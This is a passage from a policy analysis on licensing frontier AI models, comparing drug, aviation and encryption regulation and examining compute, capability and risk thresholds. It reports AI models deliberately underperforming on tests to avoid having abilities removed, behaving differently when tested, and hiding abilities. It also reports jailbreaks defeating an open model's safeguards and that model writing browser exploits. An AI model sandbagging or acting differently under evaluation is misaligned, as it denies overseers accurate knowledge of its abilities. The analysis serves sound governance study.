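**Tests that measure the risk.** Drug regulators know many of the harms a drug can cause, such as liver damage, and can estimate how often they happen. If a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 1,000, a trial with 3,000 patients has about a 95 per cent chance of producing at least one case, because 1 − 0.999^3000 ≈ 0.95. Regulators cannot measure an AI model's chance of causing a disaster this way, because they would have to release a dangerous model thousands of times. Carpenter and Ezell distinguish two problems. Regulators may be able to list the possible harms but not assign probabilities to them, or they may be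 unable even to list them. American regulators had the second problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when their stress tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

Testers can measure some dangerous abilities fairly well. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives models 70 short cybersecurity tasks at four levels of difficulty, with five attempts at each. It also tests them on simulated computer networks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) describes one network of about 20 machines that requires a 32-step attack, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The institute runs each model ten times and records how far it gets. But the networks have no active defenders, and the score does not measure how many criminals would use the model or how much damage they would do.

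A supporter could reply that the FDA also relies on indirect measures. It often approves cancer drugs because they shrink tumours, for example, without waiting to see whether patients live longer. But doctors have decades of data on the connection between tumour shrinkage and survival, and still argue about how strong it is. Nobody has comparable data connecting progress through a simulated network to real harm. A model may also behave better when it is being tested, which is a problem pharmacologists do not have. Carpenter and Ezell consider the lack of established measures of catastrophic risk perhaps the most important obstacle to an FDA for AI, and that still seems right.

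**Testing and development that the regulator can observe.** A large clinical trial is hard to run in secret because it involves hospitals, patients and outside scientists. Unapproved drugs are also hard to sell in large quantities through the normal health system, because insurers will not pay for them. But an AI company can train, test and internally use a model without telling anyone. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) points out that developers may have reached their published scores earlier with private models.

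Training a frontier model leaves traces because it takes a large data centre and a lot of electricity. The data centre's operator could report very large training runs to the regulator, but those reports would show only that a company was training something. To know whether the company had tested the model properly or left out a bad result, the regulator would still need access to its staff and records. Governments can require that access by law, so AI could meet this condition, though it does not yet.

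Carpenter and Ezell suspect that approval regulation works best in an industry with a small number of large firms, though they say nobody has proved it. Frontier AI is such an industry for now because training is expensive, but falling costs could let in many more developers. The greater difficulty is that several leading firms are Chinese, including Moonshot AI, Z.ai and DeepSeek. A foreign drug company needs the FDA's approval to sell its pills in American pharmacies, whereas a foreign AI company can put its weights on a website for anyone to download, including Americans.

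Carpenter and Ezell therefore think that international agreement on rules matters far more for AI than for drugs. One reason they give for optimism is that European drug regulation was once laxer than American regulation but became stricter over time. They also stress that their objections don't show approval regulation for AI to be impossible, since the FDA's own methods improved with experience. But they acknowledge that learning from experience is a problem if some of the harms are too severe to recover from, as they might be with AI.

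### How quickly open models catch up

The biggest difference between AI and a reactor is that a model can be copied. Pathogens can multiply too, but growing and moving them takes equipment and skill. Anyone with enough storage can copy a model's weights perfectly in hours.

How much this weakens a licence depends on how soon an open-weight model can do what the best closed models do. Raschka measured the lag by taking an open model's score on an index of general ability and finding when a publicly available closed model first reached it. On 3 December 2026 the best open model was Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights in November. It grows by a day each day until somebody releases a better open model,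 so the average over time is more informative than any single figure. Epoch AI, a research group, uses a different index and puts the average since January 2026 at four months.

Some estimates of the lag are longer. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* says that open models have always been 6 to 18 months behind. An undated comparison of 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?*, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months on tests with private ones. Developers can train a model on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so public tests may make open models look closer to the frontier than they are.

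Open models probably lag further behind closed ones in cybersecurity than in general ability. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, compared models on Epoch's cybersecurity index in October 2026. The best open model was then Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give its score as 160, which is between the scores of two OpenAI models released in March and April and 11 points below the best closed models. They warn that some scores rest on only a few tests. In July, AISI estimated the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Its later tests, reported in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), suggest that the lag has stayed about the same since then, as both open and closed models have improved.

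### How much delay a licence would buy

Suppose the government requires licences for closed models but not open ones. A company finishes a closed model today, and the regulator takes R months to approve it. An open model with the same abilities will appear after L months. If the open developers do not depend on the closed model, the licence delays public access to those abilities by R or L months, whichever is shorter. If L is three months for general ability and six to seven for cybersecurity, those are the longest delays the licence can cause.

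| The regulator's decision | Delay in general ability | Delay in cybersecurity ability |
|---|---|---|
| Approval after 2 months | 2 months | 2 months |
| Approval after 8 months, a normal time for a drug | About 3 months | 6 to 7 months |
| Refusal | About 3 months | 6 to 7 months |

A regulator that worked at the FDA's pace would often approve a model after an open equivalent was available. Refusing the model outright would not delay access to its capabilities any longer. Licensing would therefore postpone each advance by a few months without preventing any of them.

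The true delay could be longer, because open developers may learn from closed models, for instance by training on their answers. Holding back a closed model would then slow its open rivals too. Nobody knows how much open developers depend on closed models, but if they depended on them completely, the delay would be the full R months, and refusing the closed model a license would stop its open rivals altogether.

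For deliberate misuse, the delay could also be much shorter than the table suggests. A company that runs a closed model on its own servers can refuse dangerous requests and ban users, whereas anyone who downloads an open model can remove its safeguards. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time in simulated tests, but never worked against the safeguarded Claude models they tested. The researchers work for Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, and more determined attackers might get past Claude's safeguards. But if a closed model's safeguards do hold, attackers have to wait for a comparable open model whether or not the closed one has been released, so a licence that covered only closed models would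 not delay them.

Extending the licence to American open-weight models would do little to change this. The best of them in December, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind the frontier, while the best Chinese model was three months behind. The licence would mostly stop Americans from publishing models weaker than the ones they could download from China.

A few months can still be valuable if people use them well. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks by itself, and gave access only to selected organisations. Fasano and colleagues report that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before GLM-5.3 arrived about five months later. But users also have to install the repairs. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 used repairs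 that had not yet reached Firefox users to work out how to attack the underlying flaws. It produced working attacks on six versions of the browser, for about $1,000 each.

The episode shows what a regulator might hope to achieve by delaying a release, although Anthropic's delay was voluntary and so does not prove that a licence is necessary. A delay would help less against a danger that nobody could fix in five months.

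### The encryption precedent

The closest precedent for licensing software that anyone can copy is the American attempt to control exports of encryption in the 1990s. The government classed strong encryption as a munition, so companies needed a State Department licence to export it. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, advised on the applications and did not want its targets to have encryption it could not break.

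Officials regulated encryption exports by the length of the key, the secret number that unlocks a message. From 1992 they gave quick approval to ordinary commercial programs with keys of up to 40 bits. A 40-bit key has 2^40, or about 1.1 trillion, possible values. Netscape made a web browser with 128-bit keys for Americans and one with 40-bit keys for everyone else. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, broke a message encrypted by the export version in eight days, using spare time on about 120 computers. Less than two years later, a student at Berkeley broke a 40-bit key in three and a half hours.

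The software also spread without licences. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, gave away a program called PGP that encrypted email, and copies soon appeared abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years and then dropped the case. The rules did not cover printed books, so MIT Press published the program's source code in book form in 1995. Two years later, volunteers in Europe scanned the printed code of a newer version and rebuilt the program legally.

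American companies complained that they were losing sales to foreign competitors. In 1999 a survey from George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries. The same year, a panel of federal appeal judges ruled that requiring a licence to publish encryption source code violated the right to free speech, although the court later withdrew the ruling to rehear the case with more judges. In January 2000, before the rehearing, the government gave up most of the controls. Companies could now export retail products of any strength to most countries after a single review.

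The export licences probably slowed the spread of strong encryption in everyday products, and the NSA may have gained a lot from the delay, though outsiders cannot tell how much. The controls also did lasting damage to security. In 2015 researchers showed that attackers could trick some modern browsers and websites into using weak encryption left over from the export rules, which had ended 15 years earlier.

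Opponents of AI licensing can point to several parallels with encryption export controls. Faster computers made the 40-bit limit obsolete, foreign suppliers met the demand, and the people who obeyed the rules bore most of the cost. But a good programmer could write strong encryption alone from published mathematics, so there was never much hope of keeping it from foreigners. Nobody can train a frontier model that way. Exporting a model as a printed book, as was done with encryption source code, would not work either, because a trillion parameters printed at 1,000 to a page would fill a billion pages.

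The encryption rules also applied only to exports. Americans could write and share strong encryption at home, so there were always plenty of copies that could leak abroad. A licence for developing AI could apply before there is a model to copy. The precedent is therefore a strong argument against requiring licences for models that other people can easily reproduce or have already published, but a much weaker one against controls on training.

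### Licensing the training as well as the release

The main reply to the copying objection is that a frontier model, even if easy to copy, takes scarce chips and large data centres to train. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022, and about 10 per cent to China. A development licence like the one Anderljung and colleagues described could therefore cover the few companies able to carry out the largest training runs.

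*Certified Safe* builds the fullest version of this idea, borrowing most of its design from the way the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves new types of aircraft. It imagines a new federal agency that would supervise a model in five stages:

1. **Planning.** The company tells the agency how much computing power it intends to use. Only models above a compute threshold of 10^26 operations normally need to go further.
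2. **Before training.** The company applies for permission to train. It describes the model and its data, predicts how capable the model will be at several points during training, and sets out its safety and security measures. A board of officials and outside experts checks the application.
3. **During training.** The company tests saved versions of the model. If one turns out much more capable than predicted, the board can require tighter security or pause the training. Meanwhile the two sides agree on what the finished model must show and how to test it.
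4. **Before release.** The company runs the tests, using methods that bring out the model's worst behaviour. The agency has full access to the model and repeats a sample of the tests, preferably without telling the company in advance which ones.
5. **After release.** The approval covers only the uses that the company applied for. The agency keeps monitoring the model and can order the company to withdraw it.

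This proposal would solve several problems with the drug analogy. The agency could observe development from the start, and a company that fine-tuned its model during the review would have to repeat much of the testing. Planning the tests during training would also save time. Data centres would need certificates for the level of attack they could withstand, so a company could not train a very capable model in a poorly protected building. Even so, the proposal cites RAND research suggesting that heavy spending on security might not keep out the most capable governments.

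The plan is weakest in defining the requirements a safe model must meet. FAA requirements are exact. For example, an aircraft's emergency lights must stay bright enough for at least ten minutes after an emergency landing. *Certified Safe* asks for equally specific and testable AI requirements, but it does not propose a full list and accepts that some would have to be abstract at first. An agency could therefore follow every step of the procedure and still not know whether the model was safe.

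Aircraft approval is also a less reassuring example than the proposal suggests. *Certified Safe* notes that American commercial aviation had only two deaths between 2010 and 2024. But the FAA had approved the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed in Indonesia in 2018 and in Ethiopia in 2019, killing 346 people. A flaw in the flight-control software contributed to both crashes, and Boeing later admitted that employees had misled the FAA about that software. *Certified Safe* recognises that an AI company might also deceive its regulator, by falsifying its results or releasing a different model from the one the agency had approved.

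Chips are scarce enough to keep the number of leading developers small, but this scarcity has not given those developers a long lead. Chinese companies got within about three months of the frontier in general ability even though China had received only about a tenth of the world's AI computing power. Better security at American data centres would prevent thefts, but it would not stop a foreign company from training a similar model and publishing the weights. To prevent that, the United States would need China to adopt similar rules, or would have to restrict China's access to chips much more effectively.

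## Thresholds based on training compute

A company planning a new model needs to know in advance whether it will need a licence. Most laws and proposals on frontier AI would decide this by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. *Certified Safe* and the Hawley–Blumenthal evaluation bill both set the threshold at 10^26 operations. The fourth premise, that a threshold can separate the models that need a licence from the rest, therefore depends first on how well training compute identifies dangerous models.

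### Why regulators count operations

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) describes several practical advantages of using compute. Companies plan large training runs carefully because chips are expensive, so they can tell a regulator roughly how many operations a run will take before it starts. The data centre operator can check the total without seeing the model or its data. Compute is also hard to game. A company could train a model to do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, but using less compute to stay under a threshold generally produces a weaker model for any given training method.

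Models trained with more compute have also tended to be more capable. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between the compute used to train a model and its loss, a measure of its errors in predicting text. Models with lower loss tend to be better at other tasks. Because compute costs money, a high threshold exempts small developers. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that renting the chips for a training run would cost about $70 million at 10^26 operations and about $7 million at 10^25, excluding staff costs.

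A simple formula gives a good estimate for the kind of model behind ChatGPT and Claude:

C ≈ 6ND

Here C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. A model with 400 billion parameters and 40 trillion tokens of data therefore takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25 operations, just under 10^26. Training it on another two trillion tokens would push the total above 10^26. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for these N counts only the parameters in use. About 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, released in 2020, would need a year at full speed to perform 10^26 operations.

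The formula covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then improve the model by fine-tuning and by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training reinforces the behaviour that scores well. Heim and Koessler wanted regulators to exclude these later stages because in 2024 fine-tuning usually added only about 1 per cent to the total, and customers would have had to measure the total again each time they fine-tuned a model. American state laws do count the later stages. Under these laws, the model in the example would cross the threshold if its developer used another 4 × 10^24 operations on reinforcement learning, about 4 per cent of the original run.

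### The numbers in law

| Law | Threshold in operations | Other tests | What crossing it triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, lower tier | 10^23 | None | Technical documentation and a copyright policy |
| EU AI Act, upper tier | 10^25 | The developer can argue that its model is safe; officials can add smaller models | Notice to the European Commission, risk assessment and security duties |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Heavier duties if annual revenue exceeds $500 million | Public reports on the model and reports of serious incidents |
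| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | 10^26 | The same revenue test | Similar duties to California's |
| US executive order of 2023 (rescinded in 2025) | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | None | Reports to the government on training, security and test results |

A developer that crosses any of these thresholds has to report, test or publish something, but does not need a licence or other approval to go ahead. *California SB 53* (2025), for example, lets a developer publish its report on a new model on the day of release. Legislators chose these thresholds for much lighter duties than licensing, although supporters of licensing often cite them as precedents.

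A 2026 amendment brought New York's RAISE Act closer to California's law. An earlier version of the act also set a minimum training cost of $100 million, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by CSIS, a Washington think tank. The amending bill from the New York State Senate (2026) adopted California's definition of a frontier model almost word for word. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the bill also replaced a compute-based definition of a "large" developer with California's revenue test. The governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

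Lowering a law's threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 extends its coverage from a handful of models to most of the frontier. CSIS cites Epoch AI estimates from May 2026 that only three models exceed 10^26 (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and around fifteen fall between the two thresholds. These are outside estimates because most companies keep their training compute secret.

The threshold for biology was lower because of a worry that a specialised model could be dangerous at a much smaller size. Heim and Koessler were unsure that the lower threshold made sense. Specialised biological tools generally need about a hundredth of the compute of a general-purpose model, so a low threshold might cover many laboratories. The tools' abilities also depend more on data quality, and researchers know much less about how those abilities improve with compute.

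### Capable models below 10^26

In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), said that Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish had stated that some of these models had advanced the frontier and that some had used far less than that amount. He also said that outsiders had generally overestimated the company's training compute.

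The lower totals include reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, as backslashN (2026) noted in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong. But another user, Vladimir Nesov, pointed out that "most" allows exceptions, and that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10^26. The threshold may therefore still cover the strongest models while missing others that are nearly as strong.

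The trend in 2024 suggested instead that every frontier model of 2026 would be above the American threshold. Heim and Koessler placed frontier models that year between 10^25 and 10^26 operations and reported that training compute was growing about fourfold a year. Two more years at that rate would have multiplied the range by 16, to between 1.6 × 10^26 and 1.6 × 10^27. Heim and Koessler did expect better methods to weaken the link between compute and risk, but gradually.

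Under SB 53, a developer must report a serious safety incident if it involves a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, but the law only encourages reports about smaller models. McCandlish said that relying on this threshold alone had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, outside the rules. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier California bill in 2024, he argued that smaller, specialised models might turn out to be as dangerous as the large ones it covered, or more so.

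### How fast the threshold ages

The main reason that capable models can fall below a fixed line is that developers keep finding ways to train them with less compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how quickly this happens. They first combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability score. They then assumed that a model's score depends on its training compute F in this way:

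score = k × ln(F) + b

k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of the training methods. The estimate of k comes from comparing models of different sizes within three families of Meta's Llama models, because models within each family shared the same methods and data. The average value of k was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given score fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

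At that rate, a result that needs 10^26 operations today will need about 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and 2.8 × 10^24 in two years. The compute required would fall below the EU's threshold after about 15 months. But the estimate of k varies a lot between the Llama families, so the forecast does too.

| Family used to estimate k | Yearly fall in compute needed | Needed after one year | Needed after two years | Time to fall from 10^26 to 10^25 |
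|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 4 times | 2.5 × 10^25 | 6.3 × 10^24 | About 20 months |
| Average of three families | 6 times | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | About 15 months |
| Llama 3.1 | 20 times | 5 × 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^23 | About 9 months |

Ho and colleagues trust the Llama 3.1 figure least. When they also allow for statistical error, their estimates range from no improvement to a fiftyfold fall each year. Even the slower rate in the table would make a threshold badly out of date within two years.

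Small developers may benefit much less from these gains than large ones. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed about 8 times less compute than the design it replaced to reach an easy target, and 29 times less to reach a harder one. They attribute most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to changes of this kind, which help more as training runs get bigger. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) likewise treats past progress as biased toward large runs, so a better method may achieve little until someone has enough compute to use it.

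If that is right, regulators should not assume that the sixfold fall will continue down to levels of compute that a university or a criminal group could afford. The finding is less reassuring for the range between 10^25 and 10^26, where large companies already work. Gundlach and colleagues also had to extrapolate from experimental models with at most about 29 million parameters to frontier models with hundreds of billions or more.

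More recent data suggest that progress may have sped up. OpenAI has published the loss of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code, measured after pre-training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. The faster fall could reflect more compute as well as better methods, so it does not show that efficiency is improving seven times faster.

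### Ability that the count misses

The state laws count the operations used in reinforcement learning toward their totals, but this technique can add far more ability than its share of the operations suggests. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had roughly the same loss after pre-training, yet scored 127 and 149 on Epoch's index of general ability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on the index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as before, roughly when developers began to focus on reinforcement learning.

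Measuring loss instead of compute would not solve this problem. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies agree on common limits based on loss and other measurements, and cross each one only when they can monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss after pre-training does not account for reinforcement learning. According to Lorica, Anthropic also worries that companies under such a limit would put more effort into reinforcement learning. A compute threshold that covered only pre-training, as Heim and Koessler recommended, would create the same incentive. The state laws count compute from both stages, which seems right.

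**Distillation.** A developer can also train a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". The developer gives the teacher many questions, collects its answers and often its reasoning, and trains the student on them. The student can then learn things that would take much more compute to learn from ordinary text. Training a student with 30 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens would take only 1.8 × 10^24 operations, well below both 10^25 and 10^26, not counting the operations used to train the teacher.

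SB 53 counts the compute used for the original training run and later changes to the same model, but does not mention the teacher model used in distillation. An introductory passage of the EU AI Act says the total should include compute used to make synthetic data, which would cover producing the teacher's answers but apparently not training the teacher. New York's legislators once planned a separate tier for distilled models that cost at least $5 million to train, but later dropped it. CSIS suggests they realised that other techniques might also produce small but powerful models. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their estimate of efficiency gains, so distillation may lower the compute needed by even more than the sixfold figure.

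Distillation needs a capable teacher model, and a regulator whose rules cover that model can ask its developer to watch for customers who collect answers in bulk. This is less useful if the teacher is an open-weight model.

Training totals also exclude the computation used each time a model performs a task. Many models can now reason at length before they answer, and a user can have a model try a task repeatedly. Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of writing a working cyberattack on each independent attempt. With 20 attempts, its chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88 per cent. An attacker who can easily check whether an attack works needs only one success, and the extra attempts do not change the training total.

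Together, these techniques can make a model more capable than one trained with more compute. Ho and colleagues gave GPT-4.5, one of the three models that Epoch put above 10^26, a score of 2.09, compared with 1.60 for the original GPT-4. OpenAI's o3-mini, a small and cheap model trained to reason, scored 2.29 at its highest setting. A threshold of 10^26 would have covered GPT-4.5 but not the higher-scoring o3-mini.

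### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler anticipated much of this criticism. They call compute a very crude proxy for risk, because the links from compute to loss, from loss to ability, and from ability to harm are all loose. In their view, a compute threshold should therefore select models for closer examination, and tests of each model's abilities should then guide the choice of safety measures. Other laws use simple numbers in this way. The EU, for instance, requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users to assess the risks they pose, without assuming that every such platform is harmful.

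Using the threshold as a first filter is a good answer to the complaint that it catches harmless models. A developer of such a model has to pay for some tests, and under the EU AI Act it can then argue that its model does not pose a systemic risk. But a first filter must not miss many dangerous models, because nobody will test the ones it lets through. Kaplan's figures show that a threshold of 10^26 now misses models at or near the frontier, so it no longer works as a first filter for the most capable models.

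A lower threshold might work better. McCandlish said that Anthropic had called 10^26 operations a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 has recommended 10^25 for large developers. The company believes that it trains more efficiently than its competitors, so the change could newly cover more of its own models than of theirs. Even a lower threshold would need frequent revision. If compute needs keep falling sixfold a year, a result that takes 5 × 10^25 operations today will take less than 10^25 in about 11 months.

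California's procedure for updating its threshold is probably too slow. Its Department of Technology must recommend updates every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but the legislature has to pass any change. The European Commission can revise the EU's threshold itself, and the EU's AI Office can designate a smaller model that it considers a systemic risk. Heim and Koessler also mention a threshold that changes automatically, such as a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. However, that threshold would depend on how much compute the biggest spenders use, and it could rise even as the compute needed for a dangerous ability fell.

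Each reduction also weakens the protection for small developers. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, the chips for a training run of 10^24 operations would cost about $700,000, which many start-ups and some universities could afford. A revenue test can exempt these developers, but it would also exempt a well-funded start-up that has a dangerous model but no product to sell yet. The findings in SB 53 state that smaller companies may pose a catastrophic risk in the future.

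The defence of compute thresholds is much weaker for licensing than for the reporting and testing duties that Heim and Koessler had in mind. They argue that a crude measure should trigger only light, provisional requirements, and that stricter requirements call for a higher threshold. Licensing is about as strict as regulation gets, which is a reason to raise the threshold, but improvements in training methods are a reason to lower it. Regulators who license deployment can avoid much of this conflict by using compute to decide which finished models to test, and the test results to decide which need a licence.

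A development licence has no such second step at the start, because there is nothing to test before training begins. The regulator has only the planned compute and the company's own forecast of the model's abilities. Kaplan's figures therefore weaken the case for development licences most. These licences offered the best reply to the copying problem, but they relied on frontier training being confined to a few enormous runs. A run of 10^25 operations needs only about 1,000 A100s working at full speed for a year, so a regulator would have to watch many more data centres to find every run of that size.

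## Thresholds based on capability, risk or the developer

Instead of relying on training compute, a regulator could require a licence if tests show that a model has a dangerous ability, if its estimated risk passes a limit, or if its developer is above a certain size. The leading AI companies already apply capability thresholds to their own models, so there is some experience of how these work.

### How companies define a dangerous ability

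Several developers publish voluntary policies that tie their safeguards to capability thresholds. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from a research centre on AI governance, these policies served as a foundation for the frontier AI laws in California, New York and the EU. The thresholds for biological and chemical weapons are the easiest to compare:

- In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the lower threshold is a model that can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it, with serious potential for catastrophic damage.
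- OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, puts its "High" level at meaningful help that enables a novice with some relevant training to create a known biological or chemical threat. The comparison is with what the novice could do using the tools available in 2021.
- Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in September 2025, puts its first level at enough help to people with low to medium resources to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale.

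OpenAI's fixed baseline matters because if testers compared each new model with the one before it, small improvements could add up to a very dangerous model without any single model crossing the threshold. Google DeepMind's definition is already partly a risk threshold, because applying it requires some idea of how much harm to expect.

Companies test their models to decide whether they meet these definitions. They usually start with quick tests of knowledge and problem-solving, then ask experts to try to get dangerous help from the model and judge the results. Google DeepMind also sets an "alert threshold" below the actual threshold to give itself time to prepare. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks in 2025, so a later version might soon reach the actual one.

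Companies have acted before they were sure that a model had reached a capability threshold. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter protections because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training to develop weapons. Two months later, OpenAI took similar precautions with its ChatGPT agent, without definitive evidence that the agent had reached the "High" level. A regulator could do the same only if the law put the burden of proof on the applicant, as drug law does. If the regulator had to prove that a model was dangerous before refusing a licence, it would probably have had to approve both products.

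Anthropic's higher threshold concerns new weapons with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19. A model crosses this threshold if a well-funded team could use it in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there may be only a few hundred. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 fell short of the threshold, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. It reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1 in September, again with some uncertainty, and neither decision followed from a score alone.

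Anthropic has also changed what happens when a model crosses a threshold. According to GovAI, the company originally promised to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. Its current policy separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. It argues that if one careful company paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace. It still promises to delay in some circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead with a highly capable model.

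This is an argument for a licence, because it would bind every company in the country at once. Anthropic itself recommends that third parties decide which developers must make a case for the safety of their systems, and whether that case is good enough. If the third party were the government and it could block releases, this would be close to approval regulation.

### Why the tests can be wrong

A test can underestimate a model if the testers fail to draw out its full capabilities, a problem known as weak elicitation. In its public history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that some of its tests before October 2024 lacked basic techniques such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several attempts. The company thought this probably had little effect on its results. But an attacker could use those techniques, and might have months to find better ones.

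Anthropic once built a safety margin into its capability tests. The tests were meant to give warning while a model was still well short of a threshold, with a sixfold buffer in "effective compute", a measure that accounts for both computing power and improvements in training methods. Anthropic dropped the fixed figure in 2024 because the science of testing was too immature to support a confident estimate of the buffer's size.

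The model may also behave differently when tested. In 2024 the research group Apollo Research gave several models an arithmetic test after letting them read that a high score would lead their developers to remove some of their abilities. Some, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then deliberately did worse. The setting was artificial, but under a capability threshold a high score also leads to restrictions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among the limits of its assessment that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes and may have stronger hidden abilities.

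Both problems make a low score less trustworthy than a high one. A model that completes a difficult task can do it, but one that fails may be incapable, badly prompted or deliberately underperforming. Regulators would have to rely mostly on low scores, because applicants would offer them as evidence that their models did not need a licence.

Even an accurate score may not predict harm. In explaining its February rewrite of the policy, Anthropic (2026) said that its models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly. The company can therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the results are not strong evidence that the risk is high either. Slower studies, such as laboratory trials, may measure the real danger more closely, but more powerful models are available by the time they finish. A licensing agency would have to either rely on inconclusive quick tests or wait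 for better results that come too late.

Tests of the finished model also come only after training. Testing saved versions along the way, as *Certified Safe* proposes, would give earlier warning. However, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, American writers on AI law and policy, point out that a model's abilities are hardest to establish during training and may not yet be settled. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), they add that developers have a reason not to look for dangerous abilities if finding one brings them under regulation. A regulator could reduce this problem by making the tests compulsory, but it would then need another threshold to decide who must run them.

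### Definitions that keep changing

Anthropic's threshold for AI that does AI research shows how hard it can be to write a lasting definition. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold is also crossed if AI progress doubles in speed, probably because of automated research, and seems likely to accelerate further.

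Doubling the rate of progress means achieving two years of normal progress in one. Suppose developers normally use three times as much compute each year and become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. The threshold would then require roughly an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in a single year. Doubling researchers' productivity would probably not be enough, because progress also depends on other things, such as chips.

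Anthropic revised this definition in April and again in July 2026. Under the July version, the threshold is not crossed if AI tools greatly speed up research but other causes slow it down, leaving the overall pace of progress unchanged. The company conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". In February, it had reported that ruling out that an earlier version of the threshold had been crossed was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

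A company can revise its policy several times a year, and probably should while it is learning. A licensing agency has less freedom to change its requirements, because applicants need to know them before spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a model, and the public needs to know that the agency did not change them to let a particular model through. The agency could define the dangerous ability in law and update the tests for it by a faster procedure, though that would still leave a lot to the judgment of its experts.

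Capability thresholds also cover only the dangers someone has listed. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found it odd that Anthropic's core list of threats still left out cyberattacks in August.

### Limits on estimated risk

A risk threshold is a limit on the estimated probability and severity of harm. The simplest version multiplies the two. A 1 in 1,000 chance each year of killing 10,000 people gives ten expected deaths a year, the same as a 1 in 10 chance each year of killing 100. A regulator may still want a stricter limit for the larger disaster, because a society can recover more easily from many small accidents than from a single very large one.

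The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's risk benchmark is that a reactor's estimated chance of serious core damage should be no more than one in 10,000 per year. The commission uses this figure to guide its decisions but does not write it into reactor licences as a legal limit.

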